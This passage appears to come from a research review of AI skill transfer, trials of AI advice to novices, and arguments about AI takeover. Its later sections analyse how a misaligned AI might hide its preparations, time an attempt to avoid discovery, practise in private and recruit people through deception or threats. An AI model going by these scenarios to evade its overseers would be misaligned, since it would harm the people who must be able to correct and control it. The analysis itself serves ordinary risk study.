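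That would be a fair test if we knew the slopes from other models, but we have only two others. From Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the odds also rose much more on RoboDojo than on the exam, as we would expect if the slope were steep. But GPT-6 Astra does worse than Fable 5.1 on the exam and slightly better on both other tests, which no single capability can explain, whatever the slopes are. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. With scores for thirty or forty models, we could tell whether Fable 5.2's robotics score is out of line with its general ability. If the score were higher than general ability could explain, that would suggest an effect of practice.

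### Patel's argument from what developers buy

Patel infers from developers' purchases of training exercises that they expect their models to go on learning poorly from experience and generalising poorly to new tasks. People can learn a program on the job, from a few instructions and their own mistakes, so they don't have to rehearse every program they might use before they start work. If models were about to learn this way, he argues, it would be pointless to build a spreadsheet exercise for them now.

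Patel's best example is a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher who was at dinner with the biologist said that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel agrees, but thinks this misses the point. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, she will have a different small problem next week, and nobody will build a training program for each one. Human workers are valuable because they don't need a training program built for every such task.

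Patel answers the objection that developers need this training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the problem of learning from experience. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill at making slides, so the skills developers are training don't fit the plan.

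The other objection, about efficiency, is stronger than Patel allows. Even a perfect learner takes time to teach. If a million copies of a model each have to spend an hour learning the same spreadsheet program, the developer could replace those million hours with one course of training. A company with excellent general learners would still buy the course, for the same reason that hospitals hire nurses who have already trained. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but replies that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

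That reply makes a sound point about jobs, but it weakens the inference from the purchases. Most of the training he describes concerns common tools, which a developer would buy whether its models learned well or badly. Suppose a developer is certain to buy such training if its models generalise poorly, and 80% likely to buy it if they generalise well. Learning of the purchase should then raise the odds that its models generalise poorly by a factor of only 1.25. Developers may also buy a set of finance exercises simply to sell a product to banks next year.

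Varied practice may also teach a model how to learn. A person who has used twenty programs picks up the twenty-first quickly, because menus and shortcuts tend to work alike. If training on a thousand simulated workplaces has the same effect on a model, then it is one way to produce general learning, even though it looks like a substitute for it. The TwinFlipper results offer mild support, since newer models learned an unfamiliar game faster. But we don't know which part of their training was responsible, and a model loses what it learned over a few attempts at a game once the record of those attempts leaves its input.

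Patel's view of the models has held up better than his inference from the purchases. In Epoch AI's trials, described earlier, the leading models still fell short of its staff's standard in late 2026. He also expected progress to continue, with human-level learning on the job perhaps five to ten years away, so both the rising scores and the remaining failures are consistent with his view.

### A test that could separate them

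A developer could find out how much of a gain is transfer by training three copies of one model. Copy A gets no further training. Copy B gets a long course of training that leaves out one field, say visual design. Copy C gets a course of the same length with visual design included. All three then attempt new projects in visual design. If the letters stand for their scores:

share due to transfer = (B − A) / (C − A)

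Suppose A passes 18% of the projects and C passes 41%, much like the two Fable models. If B passes 36%, then 18 of the 23 points, or 78% of the gain, came from training in other fields. If B passes only 20%, that share is 9%, and nearly all of the gain came from practice. Copy B serves the same purpose as the active control group in the music studies. Without B, a researcher who compared A with C would credit the design lessons with gains that any additional training would have produced.

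The number of projects limits how small a difference the test can detect. With 240 projects, as in the Remote Labor Index, chance alone could produce a difference of about nine percentage points between two equally good copies, or somewhat less if both attempt the same projects. A test of that size can distinguish a score of 20% from 41%, but not 36% from 41%.

Deciding what counts as visual design is harder, because a model that has practised drawing charts in code has practised part of animation. The developer could therefore repeat the experiment and exclude more from training each time, starting with animation alone, then everything visual, then all work that ends in a finished file. If the share of the improvement due to transfer stays high as more is excluded, the training has improved something general, but if it falls quickly, the model has been learning tasks that share elements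 with the test.

Patel's question about learning on the job needs a different measurement. Researchers could write new software, with a manual and some odd rules, and have each copy use it for twenty tasks in a row, with feedback after each. The score on the first task would show what the copy brings from its training, and the improvement over the next nineteen would show how fast it learns. They could then compare copies that had practised on ten, a hundred or a thousand simulated workplaces for the same total time. If the copies that practised on a thousand improve faster, buying such training is a way to build a general learner. If all the copies improve at the same rate and the training helps only with familiar software, Patel is right about what the developers are doing.

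Academic researchers can do a small version of this with open models. For each field outside mathematics, Huan and colleagues had two of the three copies: the original model and one trained only on mathematics. They did not train a copy on programming, for instance, so their results show that training on mathematics added about 11 points in programming, but not how many more points training on programming itself would have added.

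## Does advice from a capable model make a novice competent?

Trials of AI agents working alone can't settle how useful a model is as an adviser, because a person taking advice still has to describe the problem, choose among the suggestions and act on one of them. The person may do the wrong thing even when the right answer is on the screen. A model that can't examine a patient or handle a test tube may still help someone who can.

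Two large randomised trials with novices, one on medical advice and one in a biology laboratory, found that access to AI models did not raise success on the main measures. Studies of people at work have found gains, though not for everyone.

### Patients with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine the problems were their own. In one description, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. About three quarters, chosen at random, consulted one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly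 a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one no more than about 48% of the time.

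The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favours answers that list more conditions, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. The gap was much smaller for the level of care, which had a single right answer.

A relevant condition came up in only 69% of conversations on average, partly because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any more symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

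The second loss came after the model had given a useful answer. At most half of the people who saw a relevant condition can have put it in their final answer:

share who answer correctly = share who see a relevant condition × share of those who keep it

34.5% = 69% × 50%

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so people did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. On these figures, a model that always suggested a relevant condition would raise the success rate to only about 50%, unless people also became better at choosing. A better model might help people choose better by asking for the missing symptoms and explaining which condition is most likely.

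The study came out in 2026, but the conversations took place between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. But higher test scores alone are a poor reason to expect users to do better. Bean and colleagues also gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while users succeeded less than 20% of the time. They then had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did best on different scenarios than people did. Developers therefore have to test a chatbot with people to learn how patients will fare with it.

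### Novices in a laboratory

The other trial involved physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete a set of biology tasks. They chose the tasks because of fears that AI could help untrained people misuse biology. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of the time. Staff told both groups what to achieve but not how. The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

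Nine completions are too few for a useful comparison. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rate without AI was 6.6%. Doubling the odds of success would have raised that to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

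The trial provides much stronger evidence about whether the novices became competent than about whether the models helped. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true success rate with AI is unlikely to be above about 13%. Most novices still could not do this work after eight weeks, whatever help the models gave.

Most forecasters had expected the AI group to do better. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median prediction for that group was 27%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 16%. The virologists, who knew the work best, predicted 40%.

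The models look better on measures of partial progress. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but these are not independent results, because the same people account for all the steps and anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

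Participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The link was about equally strong in both groups, though in the AI group it could be due to chance. These results give no sign that advice made reasoning ability less important.

No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. One of this trial's authors notes in a post for METR (2026) that four new leading models came out while it was running, and calls for new trials every six months. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. Parry and colleagues point out that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so that estimate may be too low.

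### When the answer itself is the work

Novices do much better with AI on tasks they can complete on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based biology problems. The groups were small. According to the paper, ten people without a scientific background took the written tests, and 47 people with one did the programming tasks, usually one each. Participants were given the problems and did no laboratory work, so a high score may mainly show that the model could answer the question.

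Consultants have also done unfamiliar work with a model's help. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested employees of the consulting firm BCG who were not data scientists. According to HeadTopics' Japanese report on the study, 573 took part, and a random half got ChatGPT with GPT-4 and some training in using it, while the rest got training in searching the web. The ChatGPT group did better on all three kinds of data-science task, which included programming and finding errors in a statistical model. The researchers chose problems that GPT-4 could not solve without a person's guidance, so the consultants did more than copy its answers.

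But when the researchers took ChatGPT away, the consultants had retained little or nothing. Similar losses can appear within minutes. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) describes an experiment by Grace Liu and colleagues in which 354 people solved 12 fraction problems, and half of the people had a chatbot to help. The chatbot group did better until the researchers removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, that group made more mistakes and gave up more often than people who had never had a chatbot. Skipping a problem carried no penalty, so part of the effect may be annoyance at losing the tool.

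Whether a novice who relies on a model's advice is competent depends on the conditions of the job. A novice consultant can do the analysis to the client's standard with the model available, but may be unable to answer the client's questions about the method in a meeting without it.

### Advice at work

The best-known success comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant increased the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the best agents worked slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

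Unlike the consultants, the support agents seem to have learned something from the help. The assistant may have spread the best agents' habits to the others, which *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes as consistent with the evidence. The same paper reports a newer field experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba. AI improved the agents' conversations with customers but did not resolve more of the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents.

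Small businesses in Kenya showed nearly the opposite pattern. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some business owners a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp. They could not detect any average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The researchers compared the weak businesses with similarly weak ones that had no adviser, so the fact that weak businesses often recover a little by themselves can't explain the result.

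The two groups of owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the outcome to the owner's judgement. For example, an adviser might tell the owner of a struggling food stall to cut prices, advertise more and find a cheaper supplier. Each suggestion is right for some stalls, but an owner who already earns almost nothing on each meal will lose money by cutting prices.

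### What the person still has to supply

Taken together, these studies suggest that advice helps most when the person knows what to ask, can recognise a good answer, has the necessary manual skill and gets useful feedback. The comparison is limited because no study varied one of these conditions while keeping the others fixed, and the studies used models of different ages.

Support agents rarely have to work out what to ask, because the customer's message already states the problem. Patients have to decide which symptoms to mention, and may not know that a stiff neck matters when they have a headache. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a vague worry and a usable medical question the preformulation gap, and criticizes benchmarks for starting with a usable question. The paper tests whether models ask the key questions first and correct a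 patient's unsafe plans, as doctors do when they interview patients. Of the four conditions, knowing what to ask is probably the easiest for better models to take over.

In Kenya, the weaker owners lost money by acting on the wrong suggestions, so asking well was not enough. Expertise doesn't always help people choose which advice to follow. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model made doctors only marginally better at diagnosis. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. An expert can recognise some bad advice and still reject good advice that conflicts with a first impression. People can also trust a model too much. In the BCG study, consultants who had used ChatGPT became more likely to believe that GPT-4 could solve problems that were beyond it.

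Manual skill depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is hard to convey in text. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what to do with the hands. But a lack of manual skill can't explain all the failures. More than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, although the researchers had expected this to be hard for people without a teacher. In another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, so a participant who followed those recommendations would have failed even with perfect technique.

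Feedback is quick in customer support, where an agent who sends a bad reply usually hears about it from the customer. A shop owner who follows bad advice may wait months to see the effect on profits, which also change for many other reasons. The laboratory novices could repeat each task as often as they liked, but a failed attempt doesn't show which step went wrong. An experienced colleague nearby might see the mistake as it happened. A model can do this only if someone shows it the work, and 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture. Pictures may not have been enough, since Hong and colleagues found no clear link in the cell-growing task between the number of pictures uploaded and success.

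## What do arguments about AI takeover assume about competence?

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control over human society against people's will. To succeed, a system would have to get hold of money, computers, weapons or human help and use them well, which takes practical competence. Whether it would try depends on its goals, which are a separate subject. Four influential arguments hold that advanced AI could succeed, but they differ greatly in how far they assume general ability carries over into practical skill.

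### From one skill to all the others

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six tasks at which an AI system might far surpass people: improving AI systems, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers build a system that is better than they are at improving AI.
2. The system improves itself, and each improvement helps it make the next.
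3. It becomes very good at the other five tasks as well.
4. It prepares in secret, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it.

Step 3 requires general ability to become practical competence. This would follow from step 2 if all of a model's skills came from a common mechanism, but whether they do is still unclear. If they don't, the system could use its skill at improving AI to train itself in each of the other tasks. That training would need feedback, which comes far more slowly for a strategy than for an attempted break-in.

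In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies will keep building more capable systems until one surpasses people at nearly every mental task, and that present training methods can't reliably control what such a system pursues. They argue that almost any goal would give it a use for the resources people live on, and that it would win the resulting conflict. They define intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes. Steering includes practical competence, so a system that solved olympiad problems but ran a shop at a loss would not be the kind they describe. This definition makes it easier to accept that the system would win, but it also makes rising exam scores weaker evidence that anyone is about to build one.

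Yudkowsky and Soares answer one common objection in their online piece *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* They imagine two siblings, one who composes better music and one who writes better novels. Neither is clearly smarter, but if one were better at two thousand things and the other at one, it would be silly to call them equals. Yudkowsky and Soares add that skills overlap a good deal, and that AI systems will eventually surpass people at skills of immense practical importance.

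This is a good answer to anyone who thinks "smarter" is meaningless, and the general factor in benchmark scores supports the point about overlap. The prediction could come true without any transfer if developers trained models for each important job in turn. But a count of skills doesn't tell us whether a system has the particular ones a takeover needs, just as someone who is better than a sibling at two thousand things may still be unable to swim.

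### Named skills and many copies

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith relies less on general ability, because he names specific skills. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is about systems that make plans and have both advanced capability and strategic awareness. As *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out, advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Systems with strategic awareness could roughly match a person at answering questions such as what would happen if they had more computing power or tried to stop people turning them off.

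The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that look attractive | 40% |
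| 4. Some systems seek power and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Premises 1 and 5 contain most of the assumptions about competence. If both were certain, the product would be about 20%, so on these figures doubts about competence reduce the estimated risk by a factor of about four. Premise 1 requires no transfer, because it doesn't matter how a system acquired its skills. Premise 5 is more demanding, because the systems would have to overcome people's efforts to stop them, which might take skills that are not on the list.

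Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does without superhuman skill altogether. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, assumes a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer could use the same machines to run a great many copies:

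copies running for a year = operations used in training / operations one copy uses in a year

If training an AI system takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year, the same amount of computation could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies for a system that arrives around 2036, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently. He argues that if they coordinated against people, their numbers and resources could be enough to win.

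This argument requires little further transfer only because it assumes so much competence at the start. Being able to do any remote job is a very high standard, and in Epoch AI's trials in late 2026 the best models still fell short of what one organisation expects of its staff. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so if one misreads floor plans, they all do, whereas a country of 300 million people includes pilots, plumbers and spies whose skills differ.

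Evidence that training in one field rarely helps in distant ones therefore weakens Bostrom's step 3 the most and Carlsmith's first premise much less. Such limited transfer would delay the systems that Yudkowsky, Soares and Karnofsky describe but not rule them out, because developers can fill the gaps in the systems' abilities one at a time.

### Learning without visible mistakes

A takeover would involve doing difficult things that nobody has done before. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system attempting something radically new will blunder at first, however intelligent it is. Its author distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do something, and thinks people get most of their theoretical knowledge by trying things and writing down what happened. No such records exist for something radically new. The author considers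 these blunders an extra danger, because a system that could already defeat people might also kill them by mishandling some very advanced physics.

One reader replied that an extremely intelligent system would make almost no mistakes, because it could learn from simulations. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but identical molecules follow identical rules, so a program can simulate all of them from a few measurements. The system could then use molecules to simulate cells, cells to simulate people, and people to simulate the world. The lower levels of this scheme resemble ordinary science, but the upper levels are far less plausible, because people are not identical and errors at one level carry over to the next. Simulation should therefore help much more with designing a new material than with planning a conspiracy.

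Another reader suspected that existing records contain a lot of know-how that nobody has extracted, and that a takeover might need only one workable plan. If a system thought for the equivalent of 1,000 years and then tried 100 plans at once, each with an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.99^100). But plans from a single system would probably share its misunderstandings, and one of those could ruin them all.

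Another advantage machines have over human apprentices is that one copy can learn a skill for all the others. Every new surgeon needs years of training, while a developer can install a trained model on any number of machines. A thousand robots that practise for an hour also gather a thousand hours of experience between them. But copying doesn't speed up experiments that depend on slow physical processes, such as cell growth.

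It also doesn't hide the failures. Suppose a system tries one plan after another. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to discovery with probability d, after which people stop the system for good. Its chance of succeeding before discovery is:

p / (p + d − pd)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the system has a 50% chance of succeeding before it is caught when the risk of being caught is also 1% per attempt, but only a 9% chance when that risk is 10%. Much therefore depends on whether it can practise in private. It can rehearse a break-in on its own copy of a program, where nobody sees it fail, but it can't rehearse the seizure of a real power station that way. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations, so their competence at hacking extends beyond tests.

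### When one skill is missing

Models are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so a plan might fail because the model lacks one skill. This is a more serious problem if the plan needs every skill in a set than if any one of them is enough. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of being good enough at each of Bostrom's six tasks, independently of the others. It would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being good enough at all six, but an 88% chance of being good enough at one or more. Skills tend to go together, which would bring these figures closer, but they would still be far apart.

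A system with one outstanding skill might use it to obtain others. If it could steal or earn enough money, it could buy software and pay people. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems without bodies could operate robots remotely and recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. These allies could rent servers and property for the AI systems. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities would find it hard to detect the danger.

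An AI system can get around many gaps in its practical abilities by hiring people. In Anthropic's shop, staff from Andon Labs moved the stock for Claude. But an employer has to find suitable people, instruct them and check their work, and an agent in that shop offered someone a job at an illegally low wage. Untrained helpers may also be of little use, since most novices in the laboratory trial failed even with a model's advice. A system that needed laboratory work would have to recruit skilled people, who would be the most likely to recognise what the work was for.

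### Grace's doubts about a decisive advantage

Even a system with no missing skills might not be able to overpower humanity. Many introductions to the subject begin by claiming that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would dominate people. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people owe their power mainly to knowledge shared and built up over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. On this view, a machine with one person's intelligence, or somewhat more, would gain little power from its intelligence alone.

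Grace gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. She argues that it would be a mistake to expect one system somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole society at making weapons.

This point has little force against Karnofsky's scenario, because its 300 million AI copies would make 3,000 workforces the size of the Manhattan Project's. Grace also thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating. But she points out that much of their labour would go to the tasks people gave them, and that their owners would keep the income. If the 300 million copies spent only one hour in 10,000 on a secret purpose, they would supply the labour of 30,000 full-time workers, less than a third of the Manhattan Project's workforce.

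Grace also doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages, such as money, allies and legal rights. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far too small an advantage to lead to world domination. One reply is that all people are nearly equal in ability compared with what a machine might reach. Grace doubts this because of chess, where the best and worst players differ by about 2,000 rating points, while the gap between random moves and amateur play might be anywhere from 400 to 2,800. That estimate is too imprecise to support much. In any case, the width of the human range doesn't limit how far machines can go beyond it, and chess programs now play far better than any person.

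The benefit of greater intelligence also varies with the task. Nobody can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, and chaos in the atmosphere limits every weather forecaster. In contests such as hacking, being slightly better than the opponent may be enough to win. But the opponents would have AI tools too, so Grace thinks we should compare an AI system acting for itself with people using similar models. The gap between them could be small for big, slow tasks such as advanced science, and larger where events move quickly.

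Karnofsky thinks this kind of balance would fail if the AI systems that people relied on joined the other side. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether different systems would cooperate against their users, which depends on their goals as well as their competence. Grace gives strong reasons to doubt that a single system, slightly cleverer than a person, could take over in days, but weaker reasons to doubt that hundreds of millions of copies spread through the economy for years could do so. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

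### Physical work as a test case

Any AI system that took control would eventually need to maintain power stations, repair machines and make computer chips. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that an AI able to do essentially all remote work could probably operate robots too. This is a claim of far transfer, and the evidence so far is mixed. In a test with a robot dog, Anthropic found that its latest models still struggled to move a beach ball precisely, and they rarely finished the simulated arm tasks described earlier. Epoch AI notes that most demonstrations show robots specially trained for one task in one setting, and advises against assuming transfer unless it has been shown.

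Anthropic's study *What work can robots do?* (September 2026) examined what present robots can do, whatever controls them. According to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*, it covered around 19,000 tasks from about 900 occupations, and Anthropic used Claude to help judge the robots' abilities. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that physical tasks take up 46% of working hours in the United States, and that robots can do 74% of that work. But for 49.8% of physical tasks they need a purpose-built setting, such as an assembly line. They can do about 24% in less controlled places, up to and including public streets, and cannot do the other 26.3%. Taxi drivers have the most exposed job.

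Even when a robot can do a task, it may cost more than a person. Robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, according to El Español, though Dagens PS describes the same figure as a share of working time. A robot that does hand packing costs $45,400 a year, compared with $49,000 for a person. Automating the work of welders, cleaners and dishwashers costs from 3.8 to almost six times as much as human labour. Equipment costs have historically fallen by 3% a year, and at that rate it would take 40 years for robots to become cost-competitive in 10% of tasks.

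The forecast is very sensitive to how fast costs fall. A fall of 3% a year reduces costs by about 70% over 40 years. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average price of humanoid robots from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. Some of that may reflect the sale of smaller models, and the price of the robot is only part of the cost of using it. Robots are also three to ten times slower than people, according to Epoch AI, which suggests that working 20 hours a day makes up for this. But 20 hours is only 2.5 times as long as an eight-hour shift, which is nearly enough to compensate for the fastest robots but not for the slowest.

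The cost of robots matters to takeover arguments mainly because it affects how many exist. Karnofsky expects that people will have put AI systems in charge of many robots, and perhaps weapons, before any conflict begins. If robots remain too expensive for almost all work, a hostile system will depend on human labour for much longer, and it would cut off its own electricity if it killed the people who maintain the grid. A system with its own factories could arrange them to suit robots, which could then do almost half of physical tasks, but people or existing robots would have to build the first factories.

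Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. He has an obvious interest in the prediction, and the Hindustan Times article points out that getting a robot to do a task once is much easier than getting it to do the task hundreds of times a day for years.

### Early failures and partial success

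Uneven ability affects when a system would attempt a takeover as well as whether it would succeed. Models tend to overrate their finished work, and one that overrated its takeover plan in the same way would act too early. It might break into a data centre but be unable to stop the engineers from switching off the power. The failed attempt would do some harm, but it would warn people. A system that judged its weaknesses correctly would wait, so good judgement about its own limits is one of the most dangerous skills it could have.

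Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, where there are often scattered incidents before people see a chance to act together and suddenly start fighting. He also thinks the world would keep using AI after isolated incidents because it is profitable. A reader who replied to *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* adds that developers will keep repairing the failures they can foresee, since this makes their products more useful, until only those they can't anticipate or fix remain. An early failed takeover attempt therefore helps only if developers change what the system was trying to do. If they only fix the clumsiness that exposed it, the next attempt will be more competent.

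A system can also do great harm without gaining control, because destroying things usually takes fewer skills than running them. The probabilities Carlsmith gives his first four premises multiply to a 13.5% chance that power-seeking systems do enormous damage. He puts the chance that humanity then permanently loses power at 40%, or 5.4% overall. The remaining 8.1% is the chance of enormous damage without a takeover, so on his figures an attempt that fails or stops halfway is more likely than one that succeeds.

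If evidence of missing skills lowered the probability of premise 5 from 40% to 10%, the chance of a takeover would fall to about 1.4%. The chance of enormous damage without a takeover would rise to about 12%, unless the missing skills were also needed to do the damage.

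## Does intelligence bring power over people and institutions?

An AI system that tried to take over would have to get people to obey it, or at least go along with it. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that intelligence brings much less of this power than people tend to assume in arguments about AI. He once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. Someone pointed out that, by that definition, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin.

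On that definition, the claim that intelligence brings power is trivially true, because an agent that failed to get its way wouldn't count as intelligent. If intelligence instead means the kind of reasoning that science and engineering require, the claim could be false, and Patel thinks it mostly is. Physicists don't run the world, and he suspects that extreme power correlates even more weakly with this ability than with height.

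Patel thinks power comes mainly from authority and trust, which let one person direct the work of many others. A president can command an army, however well or badly he reasons, because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. But developers mostly train models for valuable work such as programming, and he doubts that getting better at that work brings much power.

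### Friction and outside limits

Adam Elkus makes a related argument in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for everything that goes wrong when someone carries out a plan, and thinks other people are its greatest source. Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a small circle and relied on spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear, so he badly misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight. An AI system without a body would depend on people even more, and some of them would cheat it, as Uber and Lyft drivers cheated the companies' software by colluding to raise the fares it set.

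Elkus admits that none of this refutes the takeover scenarios. Putin also stayed in power after the plan failed, so his case is better evidence that clever plans go wrong than that intelligent people can't hold power.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, separate what a system can do from the power it has, and trace human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence. A model that can operate a power station, for example, has power over the station only if someone connects the two. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.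 If a bank requires two employees to sign for large payments, for example, improvements to its model won't change that requirement.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show how much power capability brings. A smarter model might persuade one of the two employees to sign, or it might break into the payment system. Agents did break into real organisations in 2026.

### Intelligence among leaders

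*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and found that intelligence correlated with leadership at 0.21, or 0.27 after a correction for range restriction. On these figures, the more intelligent of two people is the better leader 57–59% of the time. The correlation was higher when other people judged the leader's intelligence than when a written test measured it. Seeming intelligent may help more than being intelligent, or people may assume that leaders are intelligent. But intelligence correlated as strongly with objective measures of leadership as with people's impressions of it, so appearances don't fully explain the link.

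Such figures fit what Patel noticed about physicists, but they don't show that intelligence matters little at the top. Suppose intelligence correlates with power at 0.27 and both follow the usual bell curve. The most powerful person in a million would be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average in power, and the best guess for that person's intelligence is:

0.27 × 4.9 = 1.3 standard deviations above average

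That is an IQ of about 120, which roughly one person in ten reaches. Yet on the same assumptions, someone with an IQ of 130 is about 15 times as likely as someone with an IQ of 100 to gain power that only one person in a million has. Most top positions still go to people without the highest scores, because there are many more of them and a few have a great deal of the other things power requires. The bell curve may not hold that far from the average, which is hard to check because a country has only one head of government at a time.

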